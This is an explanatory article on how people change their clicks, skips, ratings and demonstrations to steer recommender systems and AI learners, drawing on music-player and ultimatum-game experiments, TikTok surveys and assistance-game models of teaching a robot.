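# How People Change Their Behavior to Steer Systems That Learn Their Preferences

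## Why a person's choice is also a message to the system that observes it

Recommender systems, pricing systems and AI assistants learn much of what people want by observing their behavior. A video app orders its feed by what a viewer watched yesterday. An online shop picks offers from past purchases, and an assistant that drafts emails can adjust to the drafts its user keeps. Each of these is a learner, a system that infers a person's preferences from behavior and then acts on the inference. When a learner observes a choice, the person gets what they chose, and the choice also changes what the learner does next. People who notice this second effect sometimes try to steer the learner by skipping a song they like or sitting through a video that bores them.

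The second effect can occur without anyone intending it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a platform that showed users a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed users' behavior for a while, but engagement and the mix of content in the feed stayed different after it ended. From several patterns in the data, such as which categories gained space in the feed, the researchers infer that this happened because the recommender trained on the temporary behavior. If they are right, the users retrained their own feeds without meaning to.

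### From behavior to an estimate of preferences

Systems that learn preferences use two kinds of evidence. Explicit feedback is a person's stated judgment, such as a like, a star rating, or a thumbs up or down. Implicit feedback comes from ordinary use, such as clicks, skips, purchases and time spent. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful because people produce it whether or not they rate anything.

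The simplest way to infer people's preferences from their behavior is to assume what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that nearly all the user models that platforms build rely on this assumption, inferring what users want from what they do.

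Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from single choices to whole courses of action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a numerical score for outcomes, and a machine searches for behavior that maximizes the total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the classic form of the method assumes the observed person maximizes reward as though no learner were present.

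Real people slip, so researchers usually loosen the first half of that assumption with a noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option c rises exponentially with its reward r(c):

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that this formula, with some adjustments, covers a wide range of human behavior, as long as the learner has the right set of options. For example, someone who hits a robot's off switch could have done nothing instead, so by the formula that person probably prefers stopping to whatever the robot was about to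 do.

The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the choice, multiplying the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability that the formula gives the observed choice under that reward. Suppose skipping a video is worth 0, β is 2, and the learner considers it equally likely that the viewer values the video at +1 or −1. A viewer who values it at +1 clicks about 88% of the time, and a viewer who values it at −1 skips about 88% of the time. After one skip, the learner therefore assigns about 88% probability to dislike, and after a second skip of a similar video, about 98%.

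That calculation is only as accurate as its model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two difficulties. Different rewards can produce exactly the same behavior, so even perfect observation leaves some ambiguity. The learner also needs a model of how preferences lead to actions, and for humans that model will always be partly wrong. The learner cannot infer both the preferences and the model from behavior alone, so it has to assume something. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates an earlier result that many pairings of a reward with a way of choosing fit the same behavior, and that favoring the simplest pairing does not, in general, recover the true preferences.

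### The exogeneity assumption, and two ways to behave

Recommender systems typically assume that a person's response to an item does not depend on the algorithm that chose it. This is called the exogeneity assumption. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) illustrates it with a skipped YouTube video. If the assumption holds, the viewer would have skipped the video whichever algorithm had recommended it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to the viewer's taste and recommend accordingly.

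Whether the assumption holds depends on how the person decides. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, give a compact statement of the two possibilities. Let Z be the item on offer at step t, B the person's response, and U(Z, B) what the person gets out of it. A person who follows the myopic policy (Cen and colleagues call it naive) picks, at each step, the response with the highest immediate payoff:

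B at step t = the response that maximizes U(Z, B) at step t

A person who follows the strategic policy picks a whole pattern of responses, π, for its expected total over all T steps of the interaction:

π = the pattern that maximizes E[ U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) ]

In the strategic sum, Z₂ and every later item depend on the person's earlier responses, through the algorithm as the person believes it works. A strategic person therefore violates exogeneity, while a myopic person satisfies it because the myopic rule doesn't include the algorithm. The two policies are the same when there is only one step.

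In the 2023 paper's slightly different version, the strategic person cares about the payoff that the interaction eventually settles into and is penalized for straying from myopic behavior. If people discounted the future, a platform could discourage steering by waiting to use new data. But people who think only "this will affect my feed", with no particular date in mind, will steer anyway.

### A cat video worth skipping

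Cen and colleagues illustrate the strategic policy with a viewer who enjoys a cat video but does not want a feed full of them. In invented numbers, the video is worth 1 to the viewer now, and skipping it is worth 0. If the viewer clicks, the next ten items are all cat videos, worth 0.3 each. If the viewer skips, the next ten are a mixed feed, worth 0.5 each.

- Click: 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4
- Skip: 0 + 10 × 0.5 = 5

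A myopic viewer clicks, since 1 beats 0. A strategic viewer with the same tastes skips.

Whether skipping is better depends on a few quantities that the learner cannot observe. Each later item is worth 0.2 more in the mixed feed, so clicking is better when fewer than five items remain. Impatience also favors clicking. A viewer who values each item 10% less than the one before still skips, but one who discounts by 15% clicks. If the viewer gives probability p to the click having its feared effect, and otherwise expects the mixed feed, clicking has an expected value of 6 − 2p, and skipping is better only when p is above one half. A viewer who thinks the app counts likes and ignores viewing can watch the video without liking it and get the full 6.

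Suppose this viewer, who values the video at +1, faces the learner from the earlier calculation, which treats a skip as 88% evidence for −1. The viewer is just as noisy as in that calculation (β = 2) but compares the long-run totals, which are 4 for watching and 5 for skipping, and so skips about 88% of the time. The learner's error therefore doesn't come from noise, because skipping is what this fan of cat videos would usually do.

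Such errors may be large. Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild mistake about how much a person weighs the future, or about how actions lead to later situations, can badly distort the inferred reward. Their theorems concern inverse reinforcement learning in general, not video feeds specifically, but a learner that assumes a strategic viewer is myopic makes both mistakes.

### Mistakes, noise and inner conflict

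People often act against their tastes by mistake, without any strategy. A viewer might tap the wrong thumbnail or open a video with a misleading title. The parameter β describes this noise, which mostly averages out with enough data because a noisy person still picks the better option more often than not. But when a viewer strategically skips the cat videos again and again, each skip makes the learner more confident of the wrong answer.

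Inner conflict is harder to distinguish from deliberate signaling. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who relied on revealed preference would refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. In their model, an impulsive self grabs the next item and a reflective self regrets it. The guest's behavior misrepresents what they want on reflection, but they are not trying to tell the host anything.

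These cases can be told apart by imagining that the person becomes convinced nobody is learning from the behavior. The guest would keep eating and the clumsy viewer would still tap the wrong thumbnail, but the strategic viewer would go back to clicking on cats. By the same logic, Cen and colleagues predict that strategic behavior should change when people's beliefs about the algorithm change, and when the length of the future it affects changes. They built a music-player experiment to test both predictions.

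A person's behavior can be strategic even if their beliefs about how the system works are wrong. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, who surveyed TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), quote one who clicks on a neglected topic, leaves, clicks again and then searches for it, and who says, "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to."

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects that users mostly do not behave strategically, partly because they have little capacity or patience for such planning. This is a fair objection to the formula taken literally, since nobody maximizes an expected sum over a hundred videos. But the cat-video viewer can reach the same decision to skip with a rule of thumb such as "don't click on what you don't want more of." How many people follow such rules would have to be measured.

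### Four reasons to steer

The viewer skipped the cat video to get a better feed. Another person could skip it for other reasons, depending on how their interests relate to the learner's.

In the most cooperative case, a person teaches a system that is meant to help them, and may give up something now so that it will serve them better later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is an inefficient way to teach it to make coffee; a good teacher slows down and shows where the spare beans are. They model this as an assistance game, in which an assistant serves a person's reward without knowing at first what it is. Steering doesn't prove distrust, since users in Haupt and colleagues' model distort their choices even though the model assumes that they and the recommender want exactly the same thing.

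People also steer a learner because it usually serves more than one person. Two housemates who share a music account may each skip songs they could tolerate, since every song left playing counts in favor of the other's taste. People who don't share an account are affected too, because recommenders compare each user with everyone else. In a model by Haupt and colleagues, viewers with minority tastes over-consume content typical of their group, including items they don't enjoy. They may also skip mainstream videos they like, because watching those doesn't distinguish them from other viewers. Some steering is aimed at other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) includes a questionnaire with separate questions on whether respondents ever interacted with an item to get it into their own recommendations and whether they did so to get it into other people's.

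A person may also expect the learner to use the knowledge against them. A shopper who buys at once at a high price gives the shop a reason to keep the price high, and someone interested in an advertisement may not click it, to avoid a month of similar ones. Unlike in the teaching case, the person benefits when the learner understands them less well. This can also lead each side to keep adapting to the other. In their theoretical paper, Cen and colleagues imagine Facebook noticing that people ration their likes and tracking how long they pause on each post instead, until users catch on and start to manage their scrolling as well. People can also hide an interest without expecting it to be used against them. One TikTok user in the survey is keenly interested in religion but keeps it off the app only because the app seems too frivolous for it.

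The last reason people steer these systems is to influence their own future behavior. Someone who knows they will give in to tempting content, as with the potato chips, can try to keep it from appearing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less after they notice their opinions drifting. In its derivations and simulations, which involve no human subjects, clicking less can limit the drift and can leave people better off if they care enough about keeping their views.

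*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what users give up through this kind of self-protection. Its example is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The listener's reflective self decides whether to press play, the impulsive self decides how long to listen, and the algorithm recommends whatever keeps people listening longest. Suppose the listener stays for 30 minutes with the singer and 10 with calm music. To get the algorithm to favor calm music, the listener must accept the singer less than a third of the time, giving up some enjoyment with each refusal. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that those who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. Users may have to look a long way ahead, but substantially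 less far if the app offers a button that takes a little effort to press, has no direct benefit, and lets them signal "not this" without leaving.

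## Experiments and surveys on whether people do this

Ordinary usage data can't show how many people steer systems that learn their preferences, because a skipped song looks the same whether the listener dislikes it or just doesn't want ten more like it. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing everyone's songs from the same random pool and changing only what they told people about the algorithm.

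### A music player with a random playlist

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel of paid study participants. They dropped 28 who had technical trouble, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was extreme, which left 657. Each person listened to music for two five-minute sessions on a player the researchers built to resemble Spotify, with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart. The player picked songs at random from 196 chart hits in 16 genres, so listeners' actions did not affect which song came next.

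The researchers varied two beliefs. The first was about future recommendations. They told half the participants that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the aim was to learn what music people in general like.

The second belief was about how the algorithm learns. Everyone began with a warm-up session, with instructions to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and a third got no new information. Combined with the two kinds of expectation, this made six groups (a 3-by-2 design).

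A myopic listener would behave the same way in all six groups, while a strategic listener would send signals through whichever channel seemed to affect the recommendations and make more effort when recommendations would follow.

Cen and colleagues chose five outcomes before collecting data. The table gives the average differences in the second session. The first two columns compare each information group with the group that got no information, and the last compares people who expected recommendations with people who did not.

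| Outcome | Read that likes count more | Read that listening time counts more | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no significant difference | no significant difference | +3.0 |
| Other clicks, such as pause or jump ahead | no significant difference | no significant difference | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song (log scale) | no significant difference | no significant difference | −0.2 |
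| Spread of listening times (log scale) | −0.2 (p = 0.06) | +0.2 (p = 0.06) | −0.3 |

The two groups that received information differed most. People who read that likes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, while people who read that listening time counted rated 6.4. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second, although the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. The information also changed how many people rated one song or none, which was 4% of the "likes" group, compared with 15% of those without information and 23% of the "listening time" group.

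People who read that listening time counted did not listen longer on average. In a five-minute session, people can signal with time by staying on some songs and leaving others quickly, which widens the spread of listening times without raising the average. The spread did widen, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05).

People who expected recommendations skipped more songs, rated more, and spent roughly a fifth less time on each one. Cen and colleagues interpret this as training the algorithm, with listeners moving through songs quickly to give more feedback instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed.

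However, part of this result arises because people who skip faster hear more songs in five minutes and so have more songs to rate. When Cen and colleagues analyzed ratings per song heard, the effect of expecting recommendations was no longer significant at the 5% level, while the effect of the information remained significant. Expecting recommendations made people skip faster, but it is less clear that it made them more likely to rate any given song.

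The extra activity also came mostly from people who were already active. Expecting recommendations raised the share of participants who used the rating buttons more than 20 times from 6% to 17%, but about 15% used them at most once in either case. It added 4.7 ratings among people who use music apps more than once a week and 1.5 among the rest (p = 0.03 for the difference). This fits the strategic account, since regular users probably care more about good recommendations, but the researchers warn that their sample was too small to measure such differences precisely.

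### Were participants just doing what the researchers seemed to want?

Participants in an experiment sometimes guess what the researchers hope to see and then do it, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is a concern when the instructions mention likes and people then press "like" more often. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think that demand effects can't explain their results.

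The study's best argument comes from the participants who expected recommendations. Each participant saw only one of two descriptions of the study's purpose, and neither mentioned which behavior the algorithm tracked. Expecting recommendations still changed all five outcomes, including clicks on the pause and jump-ahead buttons, which no instruction mentioned.

Cen and colleagues also point to changes in behavior that the information did not cover. People who read that listening time counted rated three fewer songs than people who got no information, though their instructions did not mention ratings. They seem to have inferred that ratings now mattered less. This also suggests that people who got no information were already rating songs partly because they assumed ratings teach the algorithm, as they might on Spotify. Cen and colleagues add that the "likes" group's listening times became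 more uniform, but that change was not significant in their own analysis.

Their third reason is that responses differed by age. Expecting recommendations added 5.6 fast skips among participants under 35 and only 1.3 among older ones, who instead seemed to use the rating buttons more. Cen and colleagues doubt that a wish to please the researchers would differ by age like this. This is weaker evidence, because only the difference in skipping was significant and the researchers compared the age groups on many outcomes.

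One result fits the strategic model poorly. Under that model, information about likes should have had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations, because only their later recommendations depended on how the algorithm works. The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference of this kind on any outcome. They suggest that people already believe likes are the most effective signal and use them more whenever something is at stake. They also note that people who expected no recommendations may have steered out of habit.

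Some participants may not have been acting strategically. Those who believed they were helping to chart the public's taste may have wanted to give the study useful data, and others may have followed what sounded like a hint. The information results alone can't distinguish these people from strategic ones. The recommendation results are better evidence of planning ahead, but unlike the information results, they weaken when counted per song.

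None of the five outcomes shows whether anyone's feedback was false, because the experiment had no independent measure of which songs people enjoyed. It measured only how much feedback they gave the algorithm and through which channel. A listener who gives twice as many likes could be honest about all of them.

### What people say they do

Participants did describe giving false signals in the comments they wrote afterward, sometimes during the experiment itself. One participant loves Blink-182 but hated the song that came up, and gave it a thumbs-up anyway to hear similar bands. "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm," they explained. Another was not keen on the band but hoped its song would push the recommendations toward rock. Others described habits outside the experiment, such as leaving mediocre songs by a favorite artist playing so that the artist keeps appearing, or using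 separate accounts and private browsing to keep some interests out of their profile.

These comments answered an open question about whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as definitely strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate, with a reported standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave two examples of steering, including avoiding an advertisement for fear of seeing many more, and these may have prompted people to remember something similar.

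But self-reports can also miss steering. After the listening sessions, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed their behavior between sessions. The rest had changed theirs too, rating about two more songs when they read that likes counted and over three fewer when they read that listening time counted. Some people apparently adjust to a system that learns from them without noticing, or without thinking of it as a change.

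Haupt and colleagues asked TikTok users similar questions. In December 2022 and January 2023 they collected 100 complete responses from people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Even a representative sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, though they call the survey large-scale. Their respondents were also older than TikTok's users in general.

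Nearly 60% of respondents said they do things to influence their future feed. Many of these actions were mild. For example, 21% make sure to watch what they want to see more of, and 17% use explicit feedback such as likes, follows and "not interested" buttons. These people are thinking about the algorithm, but someone who likes a video they enjoyed is giving it accurate information. Other respondents reported giving misleading signals. One watches videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they are uninteresting, and skips videos from the wrong ones. Another likes animal videos and comedy without enjoying them when the feed gets too dark. The share of people whose behavior would mislead a learner is therefore probably smaller than 60%.

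Another question in the survey comes closer to measuring that share. Haupt and colleagues asked what people would do if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, where they would have no reason to steer. Of the 100 respondents, 28 said they would watch different things. Ten of them would watch content they don't want to be associated with, nine would watch things that would otherwise clog their feed, and nine would explore new topics. The last two groups, 18 people in all, seem to be holding back because of how the algorithm would respond. Another 59 would change nothing, and 14 of these gave the loss of personalization as their reason.

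This question prompts people to think of videos they avoid, so someone who sits through dull videos to train the feed may not think to mention that they would stop.

The survey also asked which videos people would watch to get more sports in their feed. Most chose clips about beard-trimming and weight loss. To see less make-up content, most chose football plays and weightlifting. More than half explained their choices by associations with gender. These respondents assume that the algorithm sorts people into types as well as videos into topics, and that watching a beard-trimming video makes them look like someone who watches sports. Haupt and colleagues based their model of users who signal their type partly on these answers.

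Researchers who study how people use computers call users' beliefs about how an algorithm works folk theories. Several studies have examined these beliefs among TikTok users, including one by Simpson, Hamann and Semaan (2022) on how LGBTQ+ users try to tame the algorithm. Haupt and colleagues draw on that study for the idea that people actively curate what the platform learns about them. These studies help explain what people are trying to do, but they were not designed to measure how common it is.

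### Paying to teach a machine fairness

In the surveys, people wanted better feeds for themselves. Another group of experiments let people give up money to teach a machine, sometimes only for the benefit of strangers. These experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

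Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people online and analyzed data from 213. Each played 24 rounds as the responder, receiving offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told one group that their answers would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session with a bonus three times as large. This group saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The control group heard nothing about training.

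The people training the AI rejected more unfair offers, defined as $3 or less, than the control group did (p = 0.01), but accepted fair offers about as often. The reported test statistic converts to a modest gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between the groups.

These people could have been rejecting unfair offers to benefit themselves in their next session. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, therefore added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who were training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more than the control group did, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, which was a larger gap than in the first experiment. Both also turned down more offers of $4, which the researchers counted as fair.

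Suppose a company trains an AI on the rejections so that it can make offers people will accept in ordinary dealings. The people in the data were bargaining harder than they otherwise would, so the AI would overestimate how many offers people normally reject.

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting offers. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. With 24 rounds, the expected cost was less than one cent. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, and that larger amounts might make people less motivated to train the AI. They also suggest that participants may have trained the AI for others, hoping that others were doing the same for them.

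The researchers never told participants how the AI would learn, so a person who rejected a $2 offer to teach it fairness was assuming that it would respond to rejections by offering more. The control group did not see the webcam picture, so some people may have rejected low offers because they felt watched, without thinking about what the AI would learn.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments with this game. People again changed their behavior to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI earlier kept playing the same way, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

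This persistence is hard to explain as pure strategy. Someone who rejects $2 only to teach a machine should start accepting it once the machine has stopped learning. Perhaps people began by teaching and continued out of habit, or perhaps the mention of AI training brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers. Kool raises the second possibility in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release that puts each of the five experiments at roughly 200 to 300 participants. The team had not asked about motives, and he says that participants "could just be taking the easy way out." Under either explanation, telling people that a system has stopped learning doesn't restore the behavior they would have shown if training had never come up.

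Because the change in behavior persists, a promise made afterward can't undo it, and data collected after a training period may be as skewed as data collected during it.

Privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose that they train AI on people's data and to ask for consent. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) examined whether the disclosure itself changes the data. In the first of two experiments, some participants could choose whether to opt into the training and whether to read about how their answers would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

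In the second experiment, the researchers varied how detailed the disclosure was. Detailed disclosures produced about the same reading times and the same changes in behavior as brief ones.

These results suggest that mentioning AI training is not enough to make people stricter, since people who merely agreed to it did not change. They do not show that reading caused the change, at least where reading was voluntary, because people who care about fairness may be more likely both to read about the AI and to reject a bad offer. Whatever the cause, a company that trained on these answers would be mixing data from people who were trying to teach the AI with data from people who were just playing the game.

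### Short experiments and live platforms

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier and co-authors doubted that users do much to steer their recommendations. The experiments made steering unusually easy, so they do not refute this view. Cen and colleagues told people what information the algorithm used, and the promised recommendations were only minutes away. On a real platform, users have to guess which signals count, and a change in their feed may take days to appear and could have some other cause.

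Laboratory experiments could also understate how often people steer. A single list of recommended songs matters less to people than a feed they open every day, and they have months to work out what affects that feed. Cen and colleagues expect more steering on TikTok than in their experiment because TikTok's users are more aware of the algorithm.

These studies show only that people use rules of thumb, but even those can have large effects. One sentence of instruction nearly doubled the number of ratings people gave to the same random songs, and a system that treated ratings as a measure of enthusiasm would have inferred that the two groups differed greatly in how much they liked the music.

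The samples limit all of these findings. In the studies with details available, every participant was recruited online to do short tasks for pay. These workers may be unusually aware that software is evaluating them, and a session of a few minutes can't show whether someone would keep steering for a year. The experiments also report averages, so they can't show how many people steered. Cen and colleagues point out that when some people respond to information by rating more and others by rating less, the average can hide both responses.

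Measuring the behavior on a live platform is harder because the platform's records mix people's tastes with their beliefs about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tries a new algorithm and sees more likes. The algorithm would look successful whether users preferred its recommendations or disliked most of them and were pressing "like" on the few good ones to change the feed.

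Two field studies examine related behavior but don't answer the question. The users in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* seem to have changed their feeds, but not on purpose. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied how contributors to the photo site Unsplash changed their behavior when their works became training data for commercial AI. Those contributors knew that AI was being trained on their work, but they were deciding what to supply to it, whereas a TikTok user is trying to improve what the app shows them.

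A direct test would combine the music experiment with the private-mode question. A platform could truthfully tell a random group of users that nothing they did for the next week would affect their recommendations, and choose their feeds in the same way as a comparison group's. Any difference in what the two groups watched and skipped would be an estimate of how much people had been steering.

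## Teaching an assistant that wants to help

The listeners in the music experiment had no reason to mislead the player. They expected it to find songs they would like, but they still changed their behavior so that it would learn more from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that acting naturally can be a mistake even when the learner's only goal is to serve the person.

### The assistance game

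The assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world and act. Each then sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on the result and on θ, a number or set of numbers that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot starts out knowing only how probable each value of θ is.

In the assistance game, the robot's aim from the start is to earn as much of the human's reward as it can, whatever that reward turns out to be. A robot that instead copied the reward it inferred from watching someone drink coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. The rules don't require teaching or learning, but the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning because the robot can't help much without knowing θ.

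Each human action therefore earns reward now and also gives the robot evidence about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human and the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ. The human has to weigh an action's immediate reward against its effect on the robot's belief.

### Paperclips and staples

In their smallest example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

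The robot will learn nothing more, so it should act as if θ equaled the average of the values it still considers possible. Fifty paperclips and fifty staples are worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50 for any θ. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9, and ninety staples are better only if θ is below 4/9. Between those values, the robot should make fifty of each.

Now suppose the human makes whatever has the most immediate value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by an expert. The human makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

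That is a poor outcome for someone with θ = 0.49, who likes the two items almost equally. This is what each choice brings that person:

| Human makes | Worth now | Robot then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By giving up 0.02 now, the person gets 4.10 more from the robot. For other values of θ, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is therefore best when both of these hold:

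- 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.446
- 51 ≥ 92θ, which means θ ≤ 51/92, or about 0.554

The robot has no reason to change its behavior in response. If it knows the new thresholds and sees one of each item, it infers that θ lies between them, with an average of 0.5, and still makes 50 of each. If it sees two staples, its average estimate of θ is now about 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give these same thresholds for the game's optimal equilibrium.

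If only the human's two items mattered, making one of each would be best only at θ = 0.5. If only the robot's output mattered, the human would signal for a mix down to θ = 4/9, or about 0.444. The threshold of 0.446 is close to 0.444 because the robot makes far more than the human does. Someone with θ = 0.445 would still prefer the robot to make a mix, but they would gain only 0.05 from it and lose 0.11 on their own two items by signaling for it.

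Most people in this game have no need to teach, because about 11% of possible tastes fall between the two thresholds. Averaged over all tastes, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3. A person with θ = 0.2 does best by making two staples, as an expert would. The gain from teaching depends on how much the natural choice fails to reveal about a person's taste. Here people with θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.05 would both naturally make two staples, although they want different things from the robot.

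### Why an expert's demonstration is not a best response

A player's best response is the action that serves them best, given what the others do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning is part of the robot's best response to a human who acts as an expert would alone. But in some games, including the one above, the human's best response to that robot is to act differently, which violates the assumption that justifies the method.

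Changing one's behavior to teach a robot may not help in every game. If a person's natural behavior already gave the robot all the information it needed, the person would gain nothing by departing from it.

In the paperclip game, it is easy to check every option. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximation that works when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how close the robot is to various landmarks. A common kind of inverse reinforcement learning adds up the features along the path that the human demonstrates and then looks for behavior that produces the same totals. A teacher who knows this can choose a path, τ, by the following rule:

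τ = the path that maximizes φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, so the first term is the reward that the path earns. φ_θ is the average list of totals that the robot predicts for someone with preferences θ. The second term penalizes paths whose totals are far from that average, and η sets how much weight the teacher gives this penalty relative to the reward.

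The rule differs from expert behavior because the robot models people as somewhat noisy. Suppose a map has two good areas, one slightly better than the other. An expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the best spot is and little else. Noisy people with the same preferences would spend time in both areas, so the teacher visits both in a single trip to imitate their average behavior.

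Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a grid where each landmark had a positive or negative value that faded with distance. After watching one demonstration, the robot started from a random position and acted on the values it had inferred. The researchers ran 500 random sets of values with three landmarks and with ten. The teaching paths beat the expert paths on all three measures, including regret, the reward lost because the robot acted on its estimate instead of the true values.

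They also varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy person. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from any path. One that expects perfection concludes that many different preferences would lead to the same path, so the teacher can't show it which is right.

The human in these tests was a program that knew exactly how the robot would learn. The theory of optimal play makes an even stronger assumption, that the two players can agree on a joint strategy before the human learns θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues later sped up the calculation of such strategies by using the fact that the human has full information. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) made the strategies more human by basing its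 solution on psychologists' models of how people make decisions and reason about each other's minds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would teach instead of acting as experts, but they didn't test this on people.

### Showing a task and just doing it

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) studied how people behave when they want someone to learn from them. For example, a cook preparing chicken alone simply washes their hands, but one teaching a novice makes sure the novice sees them do it, to convey that raw meat shouldn't touch other food.

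Their model of showing has three layers. At the bottom is a person who is only doing the task, and who follows the noisy-choice formula. Above that is an observer who sees a path, assumes that the person is just doing the task, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward. At the top is a teacher who picks the path with that observer in mind:

P(teacher shows path j | reward R) ∝ P(observer infers R | path j)^α

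The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher picks the most informative path. A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" does better with the examples 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2, because the varied examples rule out "the number 2." Similarly, a good demonstration has to fit the true reward well and the alternatives badly.

In the first experiment, 59 people from Mechanical Turk moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned money for reaching the right goal, and the other earned money according to how well a partner did after seeing only their moves. Arriving at the goal already identifies it, but the second group still preferred routes that made their destination clear early. For two of the goals, they took such a route on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

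The second experiment gave people more to convey. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or lost the player two points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. People who were demonstrating it wandered across several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when plain white ones were available, and crossed back and forth between safe colors. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. The teaching model fit their behavior better than a model of noisy planning did, even when the researchers allowed for a lot of noise, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the detours.

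A standard inverse reinforcement learning program then learned the tile values better from the people who were showing than from those who were doing, even though it did not model them as teaching. It probably helped that Ho and colleagues restricted the program to zero or negative values for every tile except the goal. Without that restriction, a program that treats behavior as myopic might have given purple tiles a positive value after seeing someone circle on them.

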